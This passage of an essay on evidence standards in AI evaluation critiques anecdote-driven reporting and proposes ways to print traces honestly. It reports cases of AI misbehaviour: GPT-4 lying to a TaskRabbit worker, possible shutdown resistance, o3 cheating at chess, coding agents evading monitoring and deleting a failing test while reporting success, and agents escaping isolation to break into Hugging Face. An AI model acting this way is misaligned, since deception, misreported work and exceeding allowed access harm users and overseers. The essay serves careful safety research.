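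R1-Zero did improve during training, and its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But we can't tell from the excerpt whether moments like the one printed caused that improvement.

### Changes of course in a million traces

The largest count so far comes from d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with DeepSeek's method and saved copies of each model throughout training. From these copies they collected more than a million traces on cryptic crossword clues, maths problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. GPT-4o labelled whether the model switched strategies partway through each trace. On the maths problems, its labels agreed well with the majority verdict of human readers (a kappa of 0.79).

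Across all the models and puzzles, 6.3% of traces contained a change of course. The most detailed results are for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

| | Traces | With a change of course | Accuracy with one | Accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword clues | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Maths problems | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
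| All three | 723,200 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 16.4% |

Pooling tasks of different difficulty mostly explains why changing course looks so harmful in the bottom row. About 83% of the traces with a change of course come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whatever it did. The same confounding by difficulty can make verification look useful.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also compared traces on the same problem. For maths, changing course then went with a drop in accuracy of about 8 percentage points, less than half the raw gap. For crosswords, it went with a gain of about 3 points, which could easily be chance. The fair conclusion is that changes of course were rare and didn't reliably help. The drop in maths doesn't prove that they did harm, because a model may change course when an attempt is already going badly.

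They also set a stricter test for a true aha moment. The model must have failed the problem and rarely changed course on it at every earlier stage of training, and the traces that change course must now be more accurate than average. Only 1.8% of samples passed. Some of those may have passed by luck, since any gain above zero was enough and each figure came from few attempts.

The study is limited evidence about R1-Zero because the models it tested were far smaller and had much less training. The labelling also depended partly on cue words, so it would have missed changes of approach that were not stated in the trace. The results for DeepSeek's R1, a later model built with additional training, are hard to use too, because the paper reports a change of approach in about 5% of traces in one analysis and at most 0.25% in another.

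In a separate experiment, the researchers had the model answer each question, then asked it again with an added line that began, "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on the maths problems rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, though some of that gain may come from having a second attempt. The new answer was right where the old one had been wrong in 50,574 cases, and the reverse happened in 23,500. A report could therefore use hand-picked examples to suggest either that reconsidering helps or that it hurts, with tens of thousands to choose from in each case.

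Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba that trains these models, writes that "qualitative cherry-picking" often hides the messy statistics behind milestones like the aha moment.

### What ape-language research got wrong

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) make a broader case against anecdotes. They compare research on AI *scheming* with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. An AI system schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users don't share.

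Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught 132 signs to a chimpanzee called Washoe. When Washoe first saw a swan and signed "water bird", she may have invented a phrase, or she may have named the water and then the bird. To tell which, the Gardners would have needed to know how often Washoe produced pairs of signs that meant nothing. Researchers in the field tended to write down the most impressive signs without working out how many would have occurred by chance.

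The psychologist Herbert Terrace initially hoped that a chimpanzee called Nim would one day act as an interpreter. Terrace recorded and counted every interaction between Nim and the trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's most famous "sentence" was a string of 16 signs repeatedly demanding an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published the results. A list of Nim's best signs would not have revealed the prompting, so Terrace needed the complete record to find it.

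Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on scheming. In a well-known story, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. It pretended to be blind so that the worker would help. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website because the model couldn't browse. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

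They have the same concern about experiments without a proper control. Suppose researchers tell a model both to answer as many questions as possible and to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps answering. The model may be resisting shutdown, or it may be wavering between conflicting considerations. It might waver in the same way, without alarming anyone, if it were instructed to recommend one dessert and learned that another was better. Running both versions would show how much of the behaviour has to do with shutdown.

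Some of the wording also overstates the evidence. In one study, models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and the researchers described this as models knowing when they were being evaluated. But classifying transcripts of other conversations is a different ability from a model recognizing that it is being evaluated itself.

### Does one case prove anything?

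One can reasonably reply that a single case is enough if the concern is the worst that could happen. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk, but give the example of a tennis player who calls a ball out when it was in. The call could be cheating or a mistake, and an observer would have to watch more of the player's calls to tell which.

Both points are right, but they are about different claims. A verified case proves that a behaviour is possible under the conditions in which it occurred, but not why it occurred. If the TaskRabbit story is accurate, GPT-4 was able to write a useful lie to a stranger, but it might not have thought of hiring someone, or lied without pressure from the prompt. Verification also has to cover the instructions and help the model received, because what the case shows to be possible depends on them.

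Another objection is that AI models become more capable every few months, while chimpanzees don't. Summerfield and colleagues concede that the analogy fails on this point. They also accept that adding every possible control could delay a result until it no longer matters, though they think the field had favoured speed too much.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that the importance of an outcome shouldn't change how anyone assesses the evidence for it. They are responding to people who would treat any sign of scheming as strong evidence because the consequences could be catastrophic. Their argument seems correct, and it still allows a developer to restrict an agent as a precaution after one worrying trace while calling the evidence weak.

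Counting how often a behaviour occurs can strengthen a concern as well as weaken it. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games against a strong chess program, and Summerfield and colleagues agree that this justifies saying the model "often" cheated. A year after their July 2025 paper, AISI measured how often agents tried to cheat in its own cybersecurity evaluations. Those attempts weren't necessarily scheming, which also requires concealment and a strategy, but the evidence for them no longer depends on a few anecdotes.

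### From anecdotes to a rate

In August 2026, Transluce published a study that aimed to measure how often coding agents show certain behaviors, rather than rely on anecdotes. Zhang began by reading individual sessions and chose two patterns, overselling success and evading monitoring. The team then wrote definitions for a language model to use in labeling runs, tried them on 100 randomly chosen runs, and revised them after checking the cases the model had labeled severe. A second model wrote arguments against each severe label, then kept or removed it.

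The rate of around 2% for each behaviour appears next to a total of 8,600 sessions, but it comes from only one of the two collections that make up that total.

| Severe cases | Public SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Evading monitoring | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Rates, like examples, depend on the collection they come from. Pooling these collections would give about 1% for each behaviour, a figure that describes neither collection. The difference between them might come from the users, the tasks or the models, and we can't tell which from these data. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each handled a different, non-random set of sessions.

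The study still prints examples, and it handles them well. In one, an agent assigned to update a set of tests deletes one that it failed to convert, then reports "Integration Tests Converted ✅". The excerpt includes the reasoning in which the agent mentions the deletion, so readers can compare that reasoning with the report to the user. Marks show where Transluce cut the text, and a link to the full transcript lets readers check the case. They can also look up the rate and see from the example what the label means in practice.

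### A typical course made from several agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation communicated through an unsanctioned message board and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, reconstructs how this happened.

METR's report opens with a figure that follows an agent from discovering the message board to joining the attack, with three quotations from its reasoning. According to the caption, the quotations come from different agents but illustrate a typical trajectory. METR is right to disclose this, since a reader would otherwise assume one agent wrote all three. But a sequence can be uncommon even when each of its stages is common. If 70% of agents pass through each of three stages, and the stages are unrelated, only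 34% pass through all three.

METR's counts support part of the sequence. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that took part in the message board, about 700 (58%) joined the attack. To show that the whole sequence is typical, METR would also need the share of agents whose reasoning resembled all three quotations. The 58% applies only to agents that had found the board, and most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used it.

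METR could not have estimated even that percentage from the data it first received. OpenAI had assembled about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. Nearly every agent in such a collection will look involved, because the search selects for signs of involvement. METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found by searching for use of the message board, whether or not the agent had joined the attack. Some were already in the first set, so the two sets together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

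METR then tested how complete the new collection was. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any evaluator who receives traces from someone else could try a similar check by taking a random sample from an independent record and seeing how much of it the traces cover.

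METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets, with angle brackets where it was unsure of the meaning. Models also found and summarized many of the anecdotes, and METR couldn't read all of those transcripts closely enough to confirm what had happened. It worried that the selection made the agents seem more honest than they were, or more impressive and better coordinated. Hand-picking is still a problem when a model chooses the examples, and the selection rule is harder to state.

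### What to print with an example

Dubois and colleagues point out that exploring transcripts isn't enough to establish rigorous evidence, which also requires a systematic analysis across many of them. An example can still explain a finding, as long as readers know where it came from. For the lighthouse trace, a note could look like this (the numbers are invented):

> We ran the agent once on each of 1,000 questions and read 100 of the traces, chosen at random. In 9 of them, the agent claimed to have confirmation that it didn't have (95% interval: 5% to 16%). We chose this case from the nine because it is short. We cut two search results where marked. The full trace and the other eight cases are at the link.

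The note states the pool, the selection rule and the rate. "We chose it because it is short" and "this was the worst case we found" are both good rules, because they prevent readers from taking the example as typical. If a model made the choice, the note should include its instructions. If nobody has measured a rate, the note should say "we saw this once and haven't counted". Because the note takes only a few lines, a developer with an urgent warning can still publish it the same day.

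It helps to print a random trace next to the chosen one. A random trace from the whole pool shows how the agent usually behaves. If the evaluator draws instead from traces with the same label as the chosen one, the result shows what that label usually means, which may be much duller than the chosen example. The evaluator should draw the trace by random number and print whatever comes up, because drawing again until a good one appears is also hand-picking.

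A contrary case shows where the finding does not hold. For false confirmations, this could be a run in which the agent found nothing and told the user so. A paper that compares two methods should include a question on which the rival did better, and report how many questions favored each method. Zhang's definitions include a useful near miss, in which an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The claim had some basis, because the agent had written the link into the code and the update had gone through. The definitions count this as a borderline case of overselling rather than a severe one.

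Evaluators should mark any cuts in an excerpt, preferably with a note of what is missing, such as "two search results omitted", instead of three dots. The note is especially useful if one of those results might have supported the agent. Evaluators should also mark paraphrases and added emphasis. The excerpt should keep the instruction the agent was following, the tool result just before the quoted words, and whatever the agent did next. An evaluator who joins quotations from several runs should label each one with its run and report how many runs contained the whole sequence.

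Each example should link to the full trace, including the prompts and grading, so that readers can check the excerpt in context. If privacy or security prevents this, an outside reader can compare the excerpt with the full trace, and the report can name that reader and list what they had access to.
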